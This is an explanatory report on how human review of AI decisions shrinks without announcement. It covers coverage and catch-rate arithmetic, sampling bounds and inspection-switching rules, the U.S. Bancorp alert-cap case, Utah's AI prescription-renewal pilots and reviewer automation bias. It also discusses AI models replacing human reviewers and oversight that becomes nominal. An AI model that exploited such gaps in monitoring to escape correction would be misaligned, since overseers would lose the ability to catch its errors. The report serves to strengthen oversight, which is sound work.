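# Detecting the Quiet Withdrawal of Human Review from AI Decision Pipelines

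## What human review of AI decisions is, and how it can be withdrawn

Human review of AI decisions means a person examines what an AI system produces and has the power to change it, before or after it takes effect. Insurers use it on claims, clinics on prescriptions, banks on fraud alerts, and social media companies on posts that software has marked for removal. Organisations commonly offer it as a safeguard when they automate decisions, and some laws require it.

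Human review requires more than a person's presence. In its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the decisions, as opposed to a formality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

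A review commitment is a statement in a law, contract, policy or public claim that human review takes place. Patients, customers and regulators rely on such commitments but often cannot check them. Quiet withdrawal is a reduction in actual review that nobody announces to the people who rely on it.

### One decision from start to finish

An imaginary insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. For each claim, the system proposes to pay or refuse. A selection rule then determines whether anybody looks at the proposal. The rule might send staff every refusal, every claim above a certain sum, or one claim in five at random. If a claim is selected, a reviewer approves or changes the proposal. The decision then takes effect, and the customer may appeal.

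People can review decisions at several points along this line. The strictest is approval beforehand. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. They contrast it with a switch, where the decision goes through unless a person stops it. The two can look almost identical on a reviewer's screen. Suppose the insurer changes "pay when a clerk approves" to "pay unless a clerk objects within the hour". The clerk, the screen and the queue remain, but a claim that nobody opens now goes through instead of waiting.

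Sampling afterwards is cheaper and doesn't delay decisions, but each decision has already taken effect by the time anyone reviews it. Baum and Laux point out that this kind of periodic review affects how the system will handle future cases. It also helps the person in the sampled case only if the organisation can still undo the decision, as it can with a refused claim but not with a tablet the patient has swallowed. An organisation can combine review before decisions take effect with sampling afterwards. In Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals, Fortune (2026) reported, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI system could work alone, and 10% of the interactions after that.

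An appeal brings in a person only when the customer asks for one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeal procedure by the number of filings, since people may not know it exists or may fear the consequences of using it. It also calls for proof that a different judge re-examines the case.

Much of the literature describes these positions in relation to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approval is the strongest control but the slowest, and under heavy volume it turns into rubber-stamping, where people approve decisions without examining them. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review works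 at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. Even a senior manager who reads only monthly totals is not reviewing decisions in the sense defined above, because they never see an individual case.

### Three forms of withdrawal

The simplest way to withdraw human review is to send fewer cases to a person. Our insurer could raise the sum above which a claim goes to staff, or cut its random sample of claims from one in five to one in fifty. Nobody has to lie, and the remaining reviewers may work as carefully as before.

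Alternatively, the cases keep arriving but the person stops examining them. The clerk still opens each claim and clicks "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

An AI system can also replace the human reviewer. The process chart still shows a review step, but another model does the reviewing, and a person sees only what that model passes on, if anything. The companies that build the most advanced AI already work this way internally. People there review less than 0.01% of what the companies' AI agents do, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). An AI reviewer may well catch errors that a tired clerk would miss, but using one does not fulfil a promise that a person will look, and somebody still has to check the AI reviewer's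 work. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that a person who signs off by relying on an unverified AI verifier is certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

Human review can lapse without anyone deciding to withdraw it. In Naito's model of review capacity, the number of outputs times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available (V × L ≤ C). Naito built the model for patent offices, courts and peer review and calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to a claims department. If 100,000 claims need six minutes each, proper review takes 10,000 hours. A staff with 2,000 hours can give six minutes to one claim in five, or 72 seconds to every claim. Either way, on Naito's account, the chance of detecting an error falls. An insurer whose business grows fivefold while its review team stays the same size will end up skipping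 claims, rushing them, or buying software to review them.

An organisation can also withdraw review openly. If the insurer tells its customers and its regulator that staff will now check only one refusal in five, the customers can complain or leave and the regulator can ask for reasons. A withdrawal is quiet when the people who rely on the commitment do not learn of the change, even if everyone inside the company knows.

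Whether a reduction in human review is justified is a separate question, and many reductions are. If an AI system rarely errs, checking every case wastes skilled people's time. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and then, as confidence grew, "incrementally release the human". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a procedure for doing this in medicine. Clinicians ordinarily begin by reviewing an AI tool's work in advance, and the tool moves to lighter monitoring only after it reaches a set rate of agreement with them.

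This is much better than reducing review because the queue is long, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. Doctors will often agree with the machine if it is usually right, but also if they have stopped looking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, also raises the agreement rate. Reviewers who rubber-stamp can therefore produce the agreement rates that are later used to justify sending them fewer cases. Even when a company has excellent data, the withdrawal is still quiet if it tells nobody, because its customers are left relying on reviews that no longer happen.

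### Coverage, catch rate and what slips through

Two numbers describe most of what can go wrong. Coverage (c) is the share of AI decisions that reach a human reviewer. The catch rate (d) is the share of wrong AI decisions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer detects and corrects. Their product, c × d, is the effective catch rate: the share of all wrong AI decisions that human review corrects, if cases go to review at random. (Naito uses a single detection probability, which corresponds to this product.)

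Suppose the insurer's system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. At first, staff review every decision and catch 80% of the errors. Then they review only 20% of decisions. Later, the remaining reviewers grow careless and catch only 20% of the errors in the decisions they review.

| Situation | c | d | c × d | Errors corrected | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
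| Staff review every decision with care | 100% | 80% | 80% | 1,600 | 400 |
| Staff review one decision in five with care | 20% | 80% | 16% | 320 | 1,680 |
| Staff review one in five and mostly rubber-stamp | 20% | 20% | 4% | 80 | 1,920 |

The sentence "our staff review AI decisions" is true in every row. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, to describe this sort of language. The phrase "human in the loop", for example, reassures listeners but doesn't specify what the human does. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a corresponding problem inside organisations, which can keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. A more exact claim, such as "a member of staff reviews every refusal", would be easier to disprove, because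 a single unreviewed refusal would make it false.

The 80% is a round assumption, but it has a precedent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the US food-assistance programme, also starts by assuming that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors put in front of them, and then tries 60% and 100%. In the insurer's case, the same variation matters less when coverage is low. At 20% coverage, 1,760 errors get through if reviewers catch 60% of those they see, and 1,600 get through even if they catch all of them. The effective catch rate cannot exceed coverage, so better training cannot make up for cases that nobody sees.

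The AI system makes the same number of mistakes throughout, but the column of corrected errors falls from 1,600 to 320 to 80, so a manager who watches only that column will conclude that the system has improved twentyfold. Naito makes the general point that an institution observes, and responds to, only the errors that its reviewers detect. Complaints would not do much to reveal the final step either, when the reviewers stop paying attention. The errors that get through then rise from 1,680 to 1,920, about 14%, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary bad year.

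An organisation can count coverage directly, if it counts honestly. A claim that times out in a veto queue without anyone opening it has not reached a person, but a carelessly designed log might record it the same way as a claim that a clerk read and let pass. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on errors that the reviewers missed, which appear in no record of corrections. Somebody has to know the right answer independently, for example by slipping known errors into the queue, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes for people who oversee AI-built software.

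The formula also assumes that claims are selected for review at random, and real selection rules usually are not random. If the insurer sends staff the fifth of claims that look riskiest, and that fifth contains 70% of the errors, careful reviewers face 1,400 errors and correct 1,120 of them. That leaves 880 errors uncorrected instead of 1,680. This is a reasonable argument for lower coverage, and it is sometimes correct. But the insurer is assuming the 70% figure, because nobody examines the remaining claims. It can test that assumption only by having people review a random sample of them. The food-assistance simulation suggests that reviewing unflagged cases is worthwhile. Across the simulated levels of AI accuracy in flagging errors, reviewing only the flagged cases met the study's target in 17 to 21 jurisdictions, while a combined approach, which can also find errors in unflagged cases,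 met it in 25 to 27.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the AI system would have to improve to offset a large cut in review. If its error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, there would be 500 errors, and careful review of one decision in five would let 420 through, about as many as full review did before. If the insurer then doubled the number of decisions, 840 would get through. Naito raises the same objection to the hope that better AI will make supervision easier, because accuracy can improve while volume grows, and the harm to people depends on the number of errors.

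### Five questions for any detection method

Logs, tests of reviewers, public reports, legal duties and outside examinations can each reveal some withdrawals and miss others. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Which form of withdrawal does the method reveal? A count of reviewed cases can expose falling coverage, but rubber-stamped cases count as reviewed, and so may cases that an AI system reviewed.

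2. How early does it reveal it? The useful measure is lead time: the time between the moment a method reveals a withdrawal and the moment harm would have revealed it. A method that starts working when injured customers go to court has little or none.

3. Who gets to see the result? Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company behind the prescription trial reports to the state every month how many of the AI system's decisions a physician reviewed and how often the two agreed. A company that kept those figures to itself could know about a withdrawal long before its patients or its regulator did.

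4. How can people game it? Reviewers who must show a certain number of changes can change things that do not matter. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* accordingly asks for qualitative reviews of cases alongside the numbers, since a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight.

5. What does it cost? Mostly the cost is the time of people who could be reviewing live cases. If the insurer has a second person independently re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen claims at six minutes each, that takes 100 hours, and at a 2% error rate those claims will contain only about 20 errors to learn from.

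## How the share of decisions that reach a person shrinks

The share of decisions that a person reviews usually falls because someone changes a number in the selection rule, or because that number stays the same while the volume of decisions grows. Organisations seldom abolish human review outright.

### The settings that determine coverage

The simplest setting is a random sampling rate. If the imaginary insurer sends a random one in five claims to reviewers, coverage is 20% at any volume, but the reviewers' work grows with the volume. When claims double, a manager has to double the reviewers' hours or halve the rate, and halving the rate has no immediate cost.

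Many AI systems give each output a score meant to estimate how likely it is to be right, and a confidence threshold sends staff only the cases that score below a chosen level. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% sends fewer claims to an insurer's staff. A software update can have the same effect even if the threshold stays at 90%. If the update makes the system more confident, more claims score above the threshold, whether or not the system has become more accurate. The threshold also never sends staff the errors that the system makes with high confidence, so the insurer still needs people to review a random sample of high-scoring claims.

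Exemptions remove whole types of case from human review, such as claims under $500 or claims from long-standing customers. Each exemption may be sensible, but reviewers see none of the exempt cases, so they will never come across evidence that the exemption was a mistake.

An organisation can also cap the review queue at the number of cases its staff can handle. If a team reviewed 10,000 claims both last year and this year while the total number of claims doubled, its workload looks stable even though the share it reviewed fell by half.

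The effects of these settings compound. Suppose 30,000 of the insurer's 100,000 claims score below 90% and go to staff. The product team exempts small claims, which removes 12,000. A software update raises a third of the remaining 18,000 above the threshold, which leaves 12,000. The reviewers can manage 10,000, so the operations manager caps the queue there. The share of claims that staff review has fallen from 30% to 10%, and probably only the operations manager thought they were cutting review. A change log might record the exemption and the cap but list the update as routine maintenance.

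### What a small sample can miss

Having people review a smaller share of decisions can be reasonable if earlier reviews found few errors. How few is low enough depends on how many cases the reviewers checked, and small samples are weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

Suppose reviewers check 250 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible when all n decisions are correct. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 1.2% after 250 correct decisions and 0.3% after 1,000. For an insurer with 100,000 decisions, those rates would mean 1,200 and 300 wrong decisions.

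That calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For example, 250 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5% if careful reviewers catch 80% of errors, but up to 6% if reviewers mostly rubber-stamp and catch 20%. The bound also applies only to the system and the mix of cases that the reviewers saw, so the count should arguably restart from zero after a software update or when a new type of claim appears.

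Continued sampling has a similar weakness. If a company makes 50,000 AI decisions a month and a fault spoils one in 1,000, a 2% sample contains 1,000 decisions and, on average, one faulty one. The chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so even perfect reviewers would miss the fault in more than a third of months. A 20% sample contains 10,000 decisions and, on average, ten faulty ones, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 20,000.

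Even when the smaller sample contains a fault, a manager couldn't reliably tell from one month's count whether the fault rate had risen. If the rate doubled to two in 1,000, the 2% sample would still contain one faulty case or none in about 41% of months. At the old rate, it would contain two or more in about 26% of months.

The chance of finding a fault depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on the percentage. If a fault affects one in 1,000 decisions, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether the sample is 2% of a company's 50,000 monthly decisions or 0.02% of 5 million. This is a fair argument for letting large organisations review a smaller share. But the larger company would make 5,000 faulty decisions a month and the smaller one 50, so each month of delay in finding the fault would harm a hundred times as many people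 at the larger company.

### Rules for lowering inspection and raising it again

Manufacturers and their customers have long had written rules for this trade-off. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch of goods, called a lot. The buyer accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The US military published its standard tables for this, MIL-STD-105, in 1950, and the international standard ISO 2859 is derived from them.

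The buyer first chooses an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate that it will tolerate from a continuing series of lots. For a limit of 1% and lots of 501 to 1,200 items, the inspector normally checks 80 items and accepts the lot if at most two are defective. Under tightened inspection the sample is still 80, but only one defect is allowable. Under reduced inspection the sample shrinks to 32. The 1999 edition of the standard's first part lays down when the inspector must or may move from one level to another:

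| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good lots, steady production, and approval from the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected lot, or irregular production, or other conditions that warrant it |
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted lots in a row |
| Tightened to a halt | Five rejected lots in total while under tightened inspection |

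The standard defines the "long run" with a score. Each sufficiently good lot adds two or three points, and a poor one resets the score to zero. Reduced inspection becomes available at 30 points, so a supplier needs at least ten good lots in a row. One bad lot can end reduced inspection. Irregular production can also end it, because the earlier results may then no longer describe what the factory is making. A software update would be a similar reason to restore fuller review of an AI system.

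Plans for AI systems commonly specify when human review will shrink, but few include a written rule for expanding it again. Without such a rule, someone has to notice the problem and persuade the organisation to pay for more review.

AI decisions usually arrive in a stream rather than in lots. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting items that arrive this way. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction. If the inspector finds a defect, they go back to checking every item until the same number in a row are good.

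Suppose the insurer adopted Dodge's plan with a run of 250 claims and a sampling rate of 10%. In the long run, staff would review about 12% of claims if the AI system made one error in 1,000 decisions, and about 58% if it made one in 100. Coverage would rise automatically with the error rate.

Those figures again assume perfect reviewers. If the system made one error in 100 but reviewers caught only a fifth of them, the plan would settle at about 15% coverage instead of 58%. Reviewers would also have a reason not to report errors, since each one they report brings them at least 250 more claims to check in full. A factory inspector faces some of the same temptation, but measuring whether a bolt is too wide leaves much less room for interpretation than judging whether a claim deserved payment. Switching rules can respond to falling quality only if someone keeps checking that the reviewers still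 find errors.

### How U.S. Bancorp fitted its alerts to its staff

A staffing cap can last for years, as it did at U.S. Bancorp, the parent of U.S. Bank, one of America's largest banks. American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. At U.S. Bank, software flagged unusual transactions and employees investigated the alerts. The software was rule-based, using preset queries and thresholds, and was not AI in the present sense, but it controlled what people saw in the same way as the selection rules described above.

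In February 2018 the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against U.S. Bancorp and an agreement to defer the prosecution. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the reporting rules, announced its own penalty the same day. According to the Justice Department, the bank had capped the number of alerts based on its staffing and resources, instead of setting thresholds to match the risk of the transactions. It also hid the practice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners were supposed to check its controls.

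To find out what the caps excluded, employees investigated a sample of transactions just outside the alert limits as if they had triggered alerts, which the bank called below-threshold testing. In November 2011 the staff concluded that between 30% and 80% of the transactions they had tested over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank stopped the testing rather than raise the caps and hire more investigators. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said that management ignored warnings about the caps from the bank's own anti-money-laundering staff.

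Those percentages apply to transactions close to the limits and probably overstate the problem further from them. When the bank later reviewed transactions it had failed to flag, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts. That is still a lot of suspicious activity to miss, and the Justice Department, FinCEN and the bank's supervisors imposed combined penalties of $613 million.

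The testing revealed the fall in coverage more than six years before the authorities announced the penalties, and it required only the time needed to investigate a sample. However, only the bank saw the results, and the managers who could lift the caps could also end the testing. Such testing protects outsiders only if someone outside the organization receives the results or at least learns when the testing stops.

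### Utah's announced reduction

Utah is openly reducing human review of prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state agreed to waive certain licensing rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI system questions patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced the partnership on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing the system as autonomous and promising that the state would share its findings publicly.

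The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, still has "draft" in its heading but carries signatures from 23 and 24 October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12, and divides the pilot into phases:

| Phase | Renewals that physicians review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every AI decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
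| Two | Every AI decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | A monthly sample of 5–10% of all renewals | Afterwards |

In every phase the system must also pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

Physicians review 100% of renewals in both phase one and phase two, so a report that gave only the share reviewed would show no change. Yet the move to phase two is arguably the biggest step for the patient, because a physician who disagrees with the AI system can no longer stop the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

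#### Patients or drug classes?

Press and legal commentary have described these phases inconsistently. Fortune reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the same count. The agreement instead counts patients, with all drugs combined, as does Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

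The agreement sorts about 190 permitted drugs into at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. Counting by class would require physicians to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Counting by patient could end advance review after 250 people, or little more than one per drug if each renewed a single medicine. The 1.2% bound for 250 clean cases would then apply to the overall mix, not to any particular class. If only ten of those patients took blood thinners and the system handled all ten correctly, the error rate for blood thinners could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

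The second phase has also caused confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as checking 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. A patient who had read only the press coverage could not tell whether a 10% sample in phase two met the state's commitment.

#### When the next phase may begin

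The agreement names benchmarks for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two starts, but does not quantify that standard.

Legion, another company, is testing AI renewals of psychiatric medicines under a similar agreement. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the system moves to monthly random sampling. The first phase therefore allows at most four disagreements. By an extension of the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that result would still be consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.7%. The first-phase threshold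 isn't especially strict for prescriptions, but an outsider can check whether Legion has met it.

Doctronic's published results would fall short of that threshold. Fierce Healthcare reported that in its first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it.

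The second figure deserves some caution because, as described, the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second look could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI system about as often as with each other. That comparison is sensible, since doctors do disagree among themselves, and it makes the 91% look better. But the reviewers in the five-month data were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small.

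The figures also give a rough idea of the review that sampling would remove. Out of 1,000 renewals that the AI system recommends, physicians in phase one would ask for more information about 90 before the prescription went out. Second physicians would consider about 60 of those requests unnecessary and agree with the other 30. If the same pattern held in phase three, a 10% sample would include about three of those 30, and physicians would review them only after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy.

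#### Escalation as a second setting

The remaining 28% of cases went to a physician because the AI system did not recommend renewal. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

Escalating fewer cases would reduce physician coverage without changing the agreed sampling rate. Under phase three, with 28% of cases escalated and a 10% sample of the rest, a physician would see about 35% of all requests. If Doctronic eliminated only the escalations that physicians thought unnecessary, the share would drop to about 27%. That would be harmless, but no one can be sure in advance that the tuning would remove only those cases. The state seems aware of the risk. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with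 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wrote of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

#### The latest phase and the monthly reports

According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, the Associated Press reported in July in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

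Besides the counts of reviewed decisions and the agreement rates, Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must cover complaints and its physicians' observations, and include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must also report any harm it learns of. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, recorded that two monthly reports had arrived and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Office and the company had agreed to adjust the scope of the data to focus first on safety. This may well have been sensible, but it means that the contents of the reports can change without a new public agreement.

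The arrangement is a great improvement on U.S. Bancorp's because a regulator receives the coverage figures each month and can notice when they fall or stop coming. The figures still come from Doctronic, though, and the commentary that Stanford Law School summarised in March found no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun an independent review.

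#### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eleven members. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

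The state refused the next day, arguing mainly that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, but it does not apply to the later phases, when a physician no longer reviews every renewal.

The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on those phases in a June letter to the board. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It said evaluators should also look for clinically significant problems that the AI system misses. It also raised automation bias, which can inflate agreement rates.

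Supporters reply that patients often wouldn't get a careful consultation without automation either. Doctronic notes in its proposal, part of the agreement, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any interaction with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. People who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, so a somewhat imperfect system could still do more good than harm. But this argument depends on the overall benefit of automation, and the state acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

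It is less clear what would restore fuller review if the later phases went badly. The state can prescribe further safeguards, demand a plan from Doctronic or terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement has no equivalent of the rule that one rejected lot ends reduced inspection. A low volume of renewals would also make it harder to decide whether to restore fuller review. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians sampled 5% of them, they would see 50 cases, and finding no errors in those cases would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

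In October 2026, Utah extended the approach by approving three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne system, made by Nolla Health, will go through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators when it launched these pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), whereas the Doctronic pilot had been running for months before its independent review began.

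## How reviewers come to approve without examining

Restoring fuller review, in Utah or elsewhere, helps only if reviewers examine the cases they receive. If they stop, the catch rate falls even though coverage stays the same. Reviewers usually stop without deciding to, because nearly every case turns out to be fine, the machine has already suggested an answer, more cases are waiting, and they get less and less practice at making the decision themselves.

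### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

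Part of the explanation is that people give up sooner when targets are rare. They inspect less of the display before deciding that nothing is there, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. They also become more reluctant to count something ambiguous as a target. This reluctance is usually sensible, since someone who thinks they have seen a very rare bird in the garden is probably wrong, but it is less sensible when the job is to find rare targets.

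Specialists do the same in their ordinary work, as *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed at a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session. This time half the scans showed cancer, and the six missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible on the scans.

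The comparison isn't perfect, because the later session was obviously an experiment, while the earlier readings appeared to be of real patients. But if that affected the radiologists' motivation, they should have been more careful with the earlier readings, and they did worse on those.

The laboratory figures suggest what happens to reviewers as an AI system improves, although the exact percentages may not carry over, because checking an insurance claim is not much like scanning an X-ray. Suppose the insurer's system gets 10% of 10,000 claims wrong and reviewers miss 16% of the errors. They correct 840 and let 160 through. If the error rate falls to 1% and reviewers then miss 30%, they correct 70 and let 30 through. Customers are much better off, so the low-prevalence effect is no reason to prefer a worse AI system. But the reviewers now spend the same hours correcting 70 errors instead of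 840, and a manager will understandably start to question why they are needed.

The effect also undermines evidence from trial periods. An insurer that measures its reviewers' catch rate while the AI system still makes many mistakes will probably overestimate how well the same people do a year later, when mistakes are rare.

Researchers have had little success eliminating the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also produced more false alarms.

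A visible failure may have a similar effect on people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which some of an agent's work contained defects that produced no warning. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came immediately after an obvious failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that alertness can fade after a single good result. Participants also often felt highly confident after missing a defect, so they would have had no reason to ask for help.

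### Automation bias

Unlike a radiologist reading a fresh scan, who has to form an opinion, a person reviewing an AI decision usually sees the AI's output first. This can bias their own judgement towards that output, an effect known as anchoring.

Pathologists sometimes repeat an AI system's mistakes even on cases they can diagnose correctly alone. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* covers 920 AI-assisted readings of tissue slides, 312 of which involved a carcinoma. The pathologists missed the diagnosis 35 times, and in 19 of those readings the AI system was wrong too. A shared error could simply mean that the slide was hard, but in a few readings (five of the 312, spread over four cases) the pathologist had found the carcinoma when working without AI.

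*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested people with an AI aid that got steadily worse. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were medical students in their final year. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the aid had been 96% accurate when tested, but had set its answers themselves. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

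The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The aid was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Half of the recordings were abnormal, and guessing at random would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed it getting worse.

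The trial also tested a popular remedy, making reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Half of the participants classified each recording first, then saw the aid's answer and could revise their own. This did not help. In the last ten recordings they averaged 52% accuracy, against 65% for those who saw the aid's answer first. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning, so on balance they were changing right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

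The trial had only 24 people in each group and one laboratory session, so it doesn't establish that asking for a judgement first is harmful in general. A real system would also rarely fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but reviewers would have more time to notice it. Asking for a judgement first also leaves a record, which is a benefit the accuracy scores don't capture. The researchers could tell that people's own ability was intact only because they had recorded their judgements before the aid answered. An insurer that kept each clerk's first and final answers could count how often clerks abandon a correct one.

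Some reviewers show the opposite of automation bias and discount what AI tells them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied screening in which a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a human colleague. Doctors can also ignore AI when it is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) used an AI system that correctly identified all 100 severe cases of a heart-valve disease, yet the cardiologists who had its help diagnosed the disease no better than before.

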